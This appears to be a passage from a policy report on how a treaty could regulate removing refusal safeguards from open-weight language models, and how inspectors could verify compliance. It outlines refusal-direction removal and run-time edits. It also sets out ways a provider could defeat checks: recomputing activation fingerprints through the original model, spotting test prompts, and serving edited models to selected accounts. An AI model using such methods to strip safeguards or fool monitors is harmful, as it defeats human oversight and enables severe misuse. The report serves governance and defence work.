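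A rule against distributing edited weights would not cover a company that sells access to an edited model, because its customers never receive the weights. But such a company is easier to regulate than an anonymous uploader, because it has an address, customers and computers that a government can inspect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market in models of this kind.

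### Release as the control point

If the loss of control over a model begins when its developer publishes the weights, governments could regulate publication rather than edits. AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities "persistent and irreversible". A developer is also far easier to identify than the many people who might edit its model.

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows the attraction and the limits of this approach. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with the weights afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require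 organizations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. They can keep requiring this for as long as they host the models, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights.

Controlling the release of a new, highly capable model's weights would prevent more misuse than a rule on edits could, because it would keep the weights away from people who can edit them in private. Release controls can't affect models that are already public, including the thousands of edited models online. For those, governments can still act against hosting sites, sellers and organizations that make edited copies.

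Restricting release would also do much more harm than a rule on edits to people who have no interest in removing refusals. Besides the benefits described earlier, AISI notes that users of open models can rely on a version that no provider can withdraw. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. A rule on edits would preserve most of these benefits, so drafters who value open release have a reason to prefer it, even though it protects less than restricting release.

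Both sides of the dispute over releasing open weights have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter in July 2026 arguing that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models and let more people look for flaws in them. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, did not. Nvidia has since announced that it is buying Hugging Face. These interests are a reason to rely more on tests by public bodies such as AISI and CAISI, though the interests don't make either side's arguments wrong.

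The US government has so far done little to regulate the release of AI models. In a framework introduced in August 2026, the Trump administration asked the largest developers to submit new models for a voluntary check before release, but it exempted open-source models.

### Legitimate uses of edited models

Any rule on removing safeguards would also affect people who have good reasons to remove them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool that automates the removal, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Weidmann also says that most demand for models without safeguards comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. This is hard to check because people who run a model on their own computers leave no public record of what they ask it.

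Security testing is the clearest legitimate use for unrestricted models. Testers need to write exploits to find out whether a system is vulnerable, and Woodward agrees that unrestricted models can help them. After a breach involving OpenAI's models in 2026, Hugging Face wanted help with its investigation, but the safeguards of leading US models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Axios gave no indication that this was an edited version, so the episode shows that refusals can obstruct defenders, but not that defenders need abliterated models. Registered access to a hosted model could meet some of this need, though not for an organization that can't send sensitive data to another company.

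Research on refusal depends on these edits more directly. Arditi and colleagues had to remove a direction to show that it controls refusal, and developers have to attempt abliteration to test a defence against it. Evaluators may also remove refusals to find out what a model can do. This work requires edited models in a laboratory, but researchers rarely need to publish them.

Other users want to correct excessive refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it declined harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Because the model is closed, they could only complain or switch to another, not edit it as users of an open model can.

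Some people also edit models to remove political censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* examined how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia answered questions about political figures. It distinguishes hard censorship, such as refusals, error messages and stock denials, from soft censorship, in which a model answers but omits or plays down important facts. Removing a refusal direction might reduce refusals, but it probably would not restore facts that the model omits from its answers. Error messages may come from a filter outside the weights, which this edit would not affect.

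Political refusals, such as refusing to discuss a politician, do not prevent harmful help as defined here, so removing them would not by itself affect safety. But a government that requires such refusals might insist that an international agreement count them as safeguards. If it did, other governments would be agreeing to help enforce censorship. Even an edit meant to remove only political refusals may also remove refusals to help with weapons, because different kinds of refusal have much in common inside a model.

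According to 何, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits of removing safeguards do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody can control an edited model after its release. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi favours research into ways for users to customize a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions. Current edits are poorly suited to that goal because removing mistaken refusals also removes many justified ones, as Joad and colleagues found.

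## Tests that could separate exempt edits from regulated ones

A treaty that exempts edits made without learning but still covers those that weaken safeguards needs a test to tell them apart. The test could depend on the method, the compute used, the size of the weight change, the editor's purpose or the measured effect on safeguards. It could also combine method and effect by exempting only listed transformations that leave safeguards intact.

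Most of these ideas have a published source. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares criteria for regulating people who modify other companies' models, including the type of modification, its compute and its effect on capability. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a whitelist of techniques. No source applies all six tests to the same edits, so the verdicts, the worked threshold and the draft clause below are new analysis.

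Six cases show how the tests differ:

- Quantization: an engineer rounds a model's weights to 4 bits, and its refusals of severely harmful requests fall slightly.
- Careless merge: a developer merges a chat model with another model to gain a skill, and most of the refusals disappear.
- Refusal removal: someone projects the refusal direction out of the weights.
- Over-refusal fix: a developer projects out a different direction, and the model stops refusing harmless questions but still refuses dangerous ones.
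- Censorship removal: a similar edit makes the model discuss banned political subjects, again without affecting dangerous requests.
- Run-time removal: software removes the refusal direction during each forward pass, and the weight file stays the same.

An exempt edit would need no permission. In the scheme Williams and colleagues sketch, anyone who made a regulated edit would have to register it and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that other measures dealt with it.

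### Method, compute and size

A method test classifies an edit by how the editor changed the weights. The simplest version, a non-learning exemption, exempts any edit that involves no training run. Williams and colleagues consider the type of modification relatively easy to establish, but warn that regulating some types may lead people to develop others.

This has happened in agriculture. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified.

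You also can't tell much about a method's effect from its name. Kadadekar tested three kinds of 4-bit quantization. With one common format, refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points in all six models, as scored by a language-model judge. With the other two, the largest changes were 51 and 57 points. Adding directional ablation to a list of regulated methods would cover refusal removal, but also the over-refusal fix and the removal of censorship, which use the same formula.

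A compute test counts the operations an edit took. All six cases fall far below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. A threshold relative to the original model's training compute, such as the EU's one third, would also be far too high. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards a model's training total once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning had improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, from roughly that point.

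A size test compares the weights before and after the edit. Pacchiardi and colleagues list the size of the update and the number of changed parameters among possible indirect measures of how much fine-tuning has altered a model. Such a test can rank edits in the wrong order for refusals, because a larger edit can affect them less than a smaller one.

Let the size of a matrix be the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If a matrix has 2,880 rows and 2,880 columns, and its weights follow a bell curve around zero, projecting out one direction removes, on average, 1/2,880 of the sum of squares. The size of the change is then √(1/2,880), or about 1.9%, of the size of the matrix.

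Suppose an engineer rounds the same matrix to 4 bits, which allow 16 values. The engineer divides the range from −3 to +3 standard deviations into 16 equal bins, each 0.375 standard deviations wide, and moves each weight to the middle of its bin. The typical rounding error is the width divided by √12, or about 0.11 standard deviations, so the change is about 11% of the size of the matrix. Real figures would differ, because quantization software uses better rounding methods and a refusal direction may account for more than an average share of the weights. But a limit of 5% would regulate this quantization and exempt the removal of refusals.

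Rank gives the same ordering, since the projection has rank one and rounding errors usually have full rank. A treaty could reverse the test and regulate low-rank changes, but this would also cover much ordinary fine-tuning with small add-ons. An evader could also raise the rank by adding a little random noise to the weights. A small change also doesn't guarantee a small effect. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) points out that even generic disturbances, such as noise in the parameters or hardware faults, may weaken a model's safety behaviour.

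### Purpose and marketing

A purpose test would classify edits by what the editor was trying to do. An inspector could look at advertisements, documentation, internal messages and the example requests used to make the edit. The test would cover refusal removal whether it was done in the weights or at run time, and would exempt an engineer who only wanted to make the file smaller.

It would also exempt the careless merge, although the merged model is as dangerous as one whose refusals were removed on purpose. Scher and colleagues see a similar limit in the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind and is not meant to stop people from making such a weapon by accident.

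People can also misstate their purpose. Yew and colleagues cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in whaling rules.

Williams and colleagues sketch a test based on knowledge as well as intent, which would cover anyone who has "intentionally or knowingly" altered a model's safeguards in a significant way. A developer who noticed that a merge had lost its refusals and published it anyway would meet this condition, but one who never checked would not, which gives careless developers a reason not to check. Williams and colleagues partly address this with a second condition, which covers anyone with other reasons to believe that a modification could have created unacceptable risk.

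### Measured effect and a conditional whitelist

An effect test gives the original and the modified model the same harmful requests and compares their refusal rates. If the rate falls by more than a set margin, the edit is regulated whatever its method or purpose, even if it was only a careless merge. The main disadvantage is that nobody knows whether an edit is regulated until someone has made it and tested the resulting model.

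Fully testing every quantized file would burden people who make dozens of them, but a simpler screen could reduce the work. Kadadekar measured how the opening words and length of refusals changed after quantization. A score based on these changes flagged all ten cases with the most worrying losses for full testing and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. The score was fitted to those same 45 versions, so it would need recalibration for other models.

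A conditional whitelist exempts an edit only if it uses a listed transformation, such as quantization, pruning or merging, and preserves the model's safeguards. Every other edit needs approval. This test is adapted from the whitelist in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which has no condition about safeguards.

Medicine and aviation have comparable systems. According to Williams and colleagues, drug makers in the EU and UK can make minor changes to a licensed medicine by notifying the regulator, but need prior approval for major ones. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not only that the new part works.

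Approving transformations in advance cannot replace the test of safeguards. The EU AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, where planned changes don't count as substantial modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered doing the same for general-purpose models by predicting how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, but they knew of no technique that could do this and doubted one would appear soon.

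The condition also makes it less useful to put an edit in a misleading category. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to pay less tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under looser environmental rules. Someone who removes a model's refusals might likewise call the edit "pruning", but the edited model would still fail the safeguard test. The drawback of a whitelist is that people with harmless new methods have to wait for approval.

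### Results for the six cases

The table assumes a compute limit of 10²² FLOP, a size limit of 5% and an effect margin that allows for slight losses. It also assumes that the treaty covers changes to a running model as well as to stored weights.

| Case | Method | Compute | Size | Purpose | Effect | Conditional whitelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Exempt | Exempt | Regulated | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
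| Careless merge | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on the models | Exempt | Regulated | Regulated |
| Refusal removal | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Regulated | Regulated | Regulated |
| Over-refusal fix | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Regulated |
| Censorship removal | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Regulated |
| Run-time removal | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Regulated | Regulated | Regulated |

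The method and compute tests exempt everything, so they cannot protect safeguards by themselves. The effect test separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones, partly because the case descriptions already include the effects. In practice, someone has to measure those effects. For instance, a fix for over-refusal often removes some justified refusals too, and would be exempt only if that loss stayed within the margin.

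Whether an edit that removes political censorship is exempt depends on which requests are in the test. It is exempt if they all concern severe harm, but would be regulated if a government succeeded in adding forbidden political questions.

Run-time removal would be exempt under all six tests if the treaty covered only stored weights. California's vetoed SB 1047 is a precedent for a broader definition. As Pistillo and Villalobos note, it counted a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative. Drafters would have to word such a definition carefully, because a prompt that tricks a model into complying also lowers its refusal rate, though it changes only the input.

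### A worked threshold for the effect test

The numbers in this example are invented. A treaty body's reference test contains 500 requests for help with severe harm, and the original model refuses 475 of them (95%). After quantization, it refuses 455 (91%). After someone projects out the refusal direction, it refuses 30 (6%). The treaty allows the refusal rate to fall by up to 10 percentage points, the same cutoff that Kadadekar used to flag dangerous losses.

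The refusal rate has fallen by 4 points in the quantized model and 89 points in the other. But the 500 requests are only a sample of what people might ask, so another sample would give somewhat different figures. Since both models answered the same requests, the uncertainty depends on how many outcomes changed. Suppose the quantized model answers 35 requests that the original refused, and refuses 15 that the original answered. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between samples, is:

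√(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

Here a is 35, b is 15 and n is 500, so the standard error is √(50 − 0.8) / 500, or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points. The loss is probably real, because the interval excludes zero, but the quantized model is exempt because the whole interval is below the 10-point margin. For the other model the interval is about 86 to 92 points, so it is clearly not exempt.

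With 100 requests and the same proportions, a is 7 and b is 3. The interval then runs from −2.1 to 10.1 points, which includes both no loss and a loss above the margin. The treaty has to specify whether an edit is exempt when the result is inconclusive. If an edit is exempt unless a test proves a loss of more than 10 points, editors gain from small, uninformative tests. If editors must show that the loss is below 10 points, they have a reason to use enough requests. Kadadekar describes the 10-point cutoff as a practical tolerance and advises anyone who needs a certified result to run a formal equivalence test.

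A margin in percentage points can also make a loss look smaller than it is. The quantized model answers 45 severely harmful requests instead of 25, an increase of 80%. A treaty could instead limit the relative increase, for example to 50%, in which case the quantized model would be regulated. However, such a limit is unstable for very cautious models, because going from one answered request to three would be a 200% increase.

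An average refusal rate can hide a large drop in one category. Suppose 50 of the 500 requests concern chemical weapons, and refusals of these fall from 48 to 28, while refusals of the others don't change. The overall rate falls by only 4 points, but the rate for chemical weapons falls by 40. Testing each category separately would reveal this, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each category's test wrongly fails a harmless edit 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, a harmless edit has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten tests.

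The way testers count refusals can matter more than the margin. For one 4-bit model in Kadadekar's study, a search for refusal phrases and a language-model judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. A second language-model judge relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten flagged cases changed category. Findings of large losses therefore seem to hold whichever language-model judge is used, but a different judge could reverse a verdict close to the margin.

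Several weaknesses come from comparing a model with an earlier version:

- A model that refused only 8% of requests to begin with cannot lose 10 points, so no edit to it would ever be regulated.
- A series of edits could lower the rate from 95% to 86%, then 77%, then 68%, with each step inside the margin. Testers would have to compare every version with the first release.
- A merge has more than one parent. If one refuses 95% of requests, another 10% and the merged model 50%, the merge has either lost 45 points or gained 40. Using the parent with the highest rate as the baseline would close this gap.

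Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to measure changes in capability in a way that adds up over successive modifications, which would help with a series of small edits. Measuring change doesn't help with models that never refused. A minimum refusal rate, such as 80%, makes more sense as a condition for releasing the original model than as a test for edits. If a treaty applied the minimum to edits, someone who only quantized a permissive model would break a rule that its developer had not broken.

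Editors who knew the 500 requests could also pass the test by restoring refusals for those and few others. Keeping the requests secret would prevent honest editors from checking their own work, so a treaty body might publish one set for practice and hold back another for inspections. Kadadekar also cites research by Egashira and colleagues in which quantization activated harmful behaviour that did not appear at full precision. A file could therefore pass the test and become unsafe when an unsuspecting user compressed it, so testers would have to examine a model in the forms people are likely to run.

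### Precedents for regulating by purpose or effect

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a test of purpose with a check on whether the stated purpose is believable. According to the text published by the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or protection, and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It applies to toxic chemicals however they are made. The convention's lists of specific chemicals serve only to guide verification, so a new poison is covered as soon as it is invented.

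An AI treaty could copy this structure by covering any method and checking whether an editor's conduct fits the stated purpose. An editor whose stated purpose is research could keep one edited copy on a laboratory's computers, but uploading it publicly and advertising it to everyone would not fit that purpose. Quantity is a weaker check for weights than for chemicals because a single file can easily be copied a million times.

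The convention also exempts a plant from being counted as a weapons production facility if the listed chemical it makes is an unavoidable by-product and no more than 3% of the total product, and if the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. A treaty on AI safeguards could treat quantization that slightly weakens a model's refusals in a similar way, by setting a numerical limit on the loss and requiring disclosure.

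US law on copy protection, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, is a closer match for safeguard removal because it protects a technical barrier. Circumvention includes acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the barrier, so the definition depends on the result, whatever the technique. People may not supply a tool if it meets any of three conditions: its primary purpose is circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or the supplier markets it for circumvention. Changing the advertising does not make a tool legal if it still meets either of the other two conditions.

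The same law has exceptions for encryption research and security testing. For the research exception, courts consider how the person shared the findings and whether they notified the copyright owner. Another exception lets people disable a feature that secretly collects personal data, if this is the "sole effect" of what they do. An equivalent exception for over-refusal fixes would be very narrow, because edits to a model nearly always have side effects.

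A less well-known part of the law prohibits the sale of certain video recorders if a model that used to comply with a copy-control technology no longer does after a redesign. For one technology, a recorder complies if its recordings show distracting lines on a "reference display device". Like the test in the worked example, this is an effect test with a baseline and a standard measurement.

The US Clean Air Act, as published by GovInfo, prohibits people from removing a vehicle's emission controls or making them inoperative. After the vehicle's sale to its final buyer, this ban applies only to people who act knowingly. The act also bans parts for which "a principal effect" is to defeat the controls. According to a fact sheet from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), this second ban applies to anyone who "knows or should know" what the part is for. "A principal effect" is broader than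 "sole effect", since a part that also improves a car's performance can still be illegal.

The Clean Air Act protects emission controls that manufacturers install to comply with regulations, so regulators know what a car should have before anyone tampers with it. A treaty on refusals might lack this advantage, because no comparable standard exists for the refusals of open-weight models.

British law now applies a purpose test to AI tools. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Its section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for creating such images, and a section on *Purported intimate image generators* has similar wording. "Adapt" could cover fine-tuning, a weight edit or a run-time change. The section on child abuse images was not yet in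 force in July 2026. The approach suits tools made for one illegal use, but most edited language models have many uses, so their purpose is harder to prove.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines a non-learning exemption with an effect condition. It is an illustration and does not come from any existing draft.

> 1. A change to a model that involves no training run is exempt from the limits on training, unless paragraph 2 applies.
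> 2. Without the technical body's approval, no person may make or distribute a change to a model that they know or should know materially weakens the model's safeguards against severe harm. This applies to changes made by any method and with any amount of computation.
> 3. A change materially weakens those safeguards if the modified model's refusal rate on the reference test is more than 10 percentage points below the original model's.

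Paragraph 2 covers every method, including small fine-tuning runs below the compute thresholds, so it matters less whether an edit counts as a "training run".

"A change to a model" is too vague, so the treaty should define it to include edits to stored weights, add-on matrices and software that alters activations, but not prompts. Drafters might also exempt weak models. Williams and colleagues suggest exempting a model if its original developer has shown that it cannot pose unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed, which would spare most small models from testing.

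The wording "make or distribute" covers private edits that inspectors would rarely discover. A clause limited to distribution would be easier to enforce and would not restrict researchers, but it would need the words "or offer access to" to cover companies that host edited models.

"Should know" prevents people from escaping responsibility by not testing, but it needs a standard of care. A treaty could require a company to run the reference test before publishing a model, and a hobbyist only to check whether the transformation is known to weaken refusals. Good text-quality scores would not be a defence, given Kadadekar's results.

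"Materially" has a clear meaning only because paragraph 3 gives a number. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps in treaties, such as the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests, prevent disputes over qualitative language. But 10 points is a policy choice, and no study links that figure to an amount of harm. The margin, the required confidence level and the reference test could go in an annex that the technical body updates.

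A treaty needs to define "severe harm" with a closed list, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material, so that the term doesn't cover refusals on political topics. Governments would still have to agree on which cyber requests to include.

"The original model" should mean the first public release or, for a merged model, its most cautious parent. Paragraph 3 does not address models that refused almost nothing at release.

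If the technical body were slow or cautious, the requirement for "approval" would harm useful work more than any other part of the clause. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body create exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that the body's director considers safe, but the United States or China can veto them. Most research on refusals could continue under a standing approval for laboratories that keep edited weights in-house, record who has access and report their findings. Like the whaling exemption, this approval would need a check that the people using it were actually doing research.

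## How inspectors could check compliance

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements involve tracking chips, because large training runs need thousands of them. Removing a model's refusals takes minutes on one machine, so inspectors would have to check models and the services built on them instead. They can do this where a provider has declared its computers and cooperates, but they have almost no way to do it on a private computer.

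### Why chip and power monitoring misses an edit

A facility with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can pick out. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), detection becomes much harder below that size. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity. At the same rate, a single chip draws about 1 kilowatt, roughly as much as a microwave oven. Their analysis does not cover consumer graphics cards.

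Sensors inside a data centre would not help much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. It excludes rules that someone could break with little computing, even inside a large data centre, because small violations could fall within the sensors' margins of error. Suppose inspectors compare the declared work of 1,000 H100s with power readings over 60 days, or 5.2 billion chip-seconds. If the readings are accurate to 1%, about 52 million chip-seconds could go unexplained, enough for about 16 million edits like the one described earlier, at about 3.3 seconds each on one chip.

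Software can also try to recognize training from power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. But computing a refusal direction takes only forward passes, so a classifier would be correct to label the job "inference". The edited model then does the same arithmetic as the original and draws about the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly points out that a model answering questions about sports looks much the same from outside as one answering questions about cybersecurity.

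The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, partly because smaller sets are harder to find and very few individuals own more. The larger gpt-oss model runs on one H100. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and write that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". They also accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

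### Fingerprints of weight files

A treaty body could keep a register of approved models and their cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a formula computes from all the data in a file. Identical files always give the same string, and a good formula makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same string. The technology is ready now, and checking even a large model takes only minutes. Saving the same weights in another file format would change the fingerprint, so the register should specify the order and format of the weights for the calculation.

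With that precaution, a changed fingerprint proves that the weights have changed, but it doesn't show how. Rounding a single weight from 0.5003 to 0.5 produces a completely different fingerprint, and so does removing every refusal. Quantized copies and fixes for over-refusal would also fail to match, so inspectors need to test the model's refusals to find out whether a mismatch matters.

A matching fingerprint does not prove that the safeguards work either. If software removes the refusal direction at run time, the weight file still matches the register, but the model no longer refuses. An add-on matrix in a separate file has the same effect. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving what a provider ran, therefore covers number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens as well as the weights.

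Quantization changes a model's fingerprint, so it would produce many harmless mismatches. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes having secure hardware quantize an approved model with known code and sign a statement linking the old and new fingerprints. Inspectors could then accept the new file without seeing the weights. The statement proves where the file came from but doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that an audit of the quantized copy could stand in for an audit of the full model. This is risky when checking refusals, because Kadadekar found that some models lost most of their refusals when quantized, so inspectors should test the version that people use.

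### Attestation in a data centre

Attestation lets an inspector check remotely what software a computer is running. As software loads, a protected part of the processor computes fingerprints of it and signs them with a secret key that the operator cannot extract. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. The approved software checks the fingerprint of the weights and stops if it does not match the expected one.

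Attestation covers the software as well as the weights, so it can catch run-time changes that a check of the weight file would miss. For example, a program that removed a direction from the model's activations would have a different fingerprint from the approved program. But the processor measures only what it loads at launch, so the approved program must not accept unlisted add-ons afterwards.

Schnabl and colleagues combine attestation with safety testing. Auditors run a test inside a protected environment, which publishes a signed result. When the provider later serves the model, the environment checks that the weights are the ones the auditors tested and attaches a signed statement linking each reply to the model and the test result. The researchers' prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B without a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000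 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 for a 16-bit version on an ordinary graphics processor.

Newer hardware is much faster. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown on Nvidia's protected chips at under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Microsoft already sells a service of this kind, with a public list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). In April 2026, Ansari still rated attestation for AI governance as needing research, partly because Nvidia's protection did not extend across several chips. That obstacle has since gone, as the systems described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also encrypt the traffic between chips.

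Physical access is harder to deal with. Secure hardware mainly protects against attackers who use software, such as a hacker who has taken over the operating system. Under a treaty, the suspect may own the machines, be able to open them and attach probes, and have a government's resources. Each side must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and China may be unwilling to trust an American company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the process on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can choose which result to trust. This makes confidentiality harder to protect, since a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could expose the model.

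### Checking a sample of replies

Inspectors could also check replies after the provider has sent them. In a method called TOPLOC, the provider records compact fingerprints of the model's activations for each reply. An inspector then runs the approved model over the same text and compares its activations with the fingerprints. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this detects changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision while tolerating harmless rounding differences. TOPLOC should also flag activations from a model whose refusal direction has been removed.

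*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider can still cheat by producing text in any way it likes and computing matching fingerprints later. For example, it could write a reply with an edited model, then run the text through the original model and record the original's activations. The extra computing deters a provider trying to save money, but not one who wants to sell a model without refusals.

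A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would prevent this. But according to the same source, such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs less computation, in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only a few randomly chosen entries.

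*FlashProve-Next* also checks whether the tokens follow the declared rule for choosing them, but it allows a small share of violations. A model edited to stop refusing could therefore pass the check. Once a reply has begun by complying, the original model might well continue it in the same way, so few later tokens would break the rule. If only the first 5 tokens of a 500-token reply break it, the violation rate is 1%.

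### Repeated tests of the model as served

Inspectors could check compliance most directly by sending harmful requests to the service that customers use and counting the refusals. They could repeat this effect test, described earlier, every month or after each update. The test would reveal a loss of refusals from a weight edit, a run-time change or careless quantization, and it needs no special hardware. Evaluators already run such tests, though governments would have to agree on the requests and the margin.

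Baker and colleagues list several limits of testing public services. The tests miss models that a company or government runs only for itself. They show how a model behaves but not why, so they can't establish whether someone removed the safeguards or the developer trained them badly. In a hosted service, a filter may also block requests that the model itself would answer.

A dishonest provider may also recognize the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies how to identify a served model from its replies, considers a provider that spots published test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. Inspectors therefore need unpublished prompts and accounts that look ordinary. If a provider secretly gives an edited model to a random 5% of accounts, inspectors with 60 accounts have about a 95% chance of reaching it, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05. If the provider offers the edited model only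 to customers it knows, adding more accounts won't help inspectors reach it.

Inspectors who have the original weights can also test whether the service's replies come from those weights. *From Models to Services* describes a statistical test that needs about ten replies per prompt and no cooperation from the provider. It detected various kinds of distortion with a median power of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical distortion nearly a quarter of the time. The prompts would have to include harmful requests, because removing refusals changes most other replies very little. Outsiders don't have the original weights of closed models, so they can only compare the service's current replies with its past ones.

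### Duties on hosting platforms and cloud providers

A site that hosts models could check uploads before publishing them. The simplest requirement would be to compare each file's fingerprint with those of known edited models. This would catch exact copies, but an uploader could evade it by changing one weight.

A platform could learn more by subtracting the original weights from the uploaded ones. The projection edit leaves the difference −r rᵀ W, in which every column is a multiple of r. In the earlier two-by-two example, the columns are (−1.2, −1.6) and (−0.48, −0.64), both multiples of (0.6, 0.8). Software could check for this pattern, but it would also flag harmless projections, and rounding or added noise could hide the pattern. A platform could therefore use the check only to choose which uploads to test for refusals.

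Such a test could be cheap for a small model. Schnabl and colleagues measured a cost of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens for an 8-billion-weight model on an ordinary graphics processor. At that rate, 500 replies of 500 tokens each would cost about 30 cents, plus the cost of judging them. Platforms could start now if they had an agreed test, but they enforce their own policies unevenly. The duty would also miss files that people share directly or through sites in countries outside the treaty.

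Cloud companies can act more easily against businesses that sell access to edited models than against the editing itself. Ansari rates their billing records and their power to cut off customers as usable today, and identity checks on customers as nearly ready. Under one proposal, a cloud company would receive a warning as a customer's chip-hours approached a threshold, but an edit can take a fraction of one chip-hour. To recognize an edited model, the company would generally have to look at the customer's code or data. It could still close the account of a business that openly sold access to an edited model, but the business could then move to another provider or buy its own chips.

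### Whistleblowers and short-notice inspections

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. An employee could report an edited model that no sensor would detect, or a test the company had rigged. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that the method would be reliable for small-scale use of AI, which takes only a few people.

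The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection if the United States and China both agreed, and the host country would then have to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site. This arrangement works better for racks of chips than for weights, because someone inside could delete a 65-gigabyte file in that time or carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. The inspectors might then have to rely on logs and interviews.

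### One edit in two settings

Suppose a treaty forbids lowering a model's refusal rate by more than 10 percentage points. Someone projects the refusal direction out of an open-weight model, and refusals of severely harmful requests fall from 95% to 6%. The editor could be a large provider that serves the model from a monitored data centre, or a private person who has downloaded the weights and works offline.

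| Check | Large provider | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Shows that the declared model's weights have changed | Nobody sees the file |
| Attestation | Reveals changed weights or software, unless someone has tampered with the hardware | The computer reports to nobody |
| Refusal test | Measures the fall of 89 points, unless the provider recognizes the testers | There is no service to test |
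| Platform or cloud duties | Add little, because the provider runs its own computers | Apply only if the person uploads the model or rents a computer |
| Whistleblowers | Several engineers would probably know | Perhaps nobody else knows |

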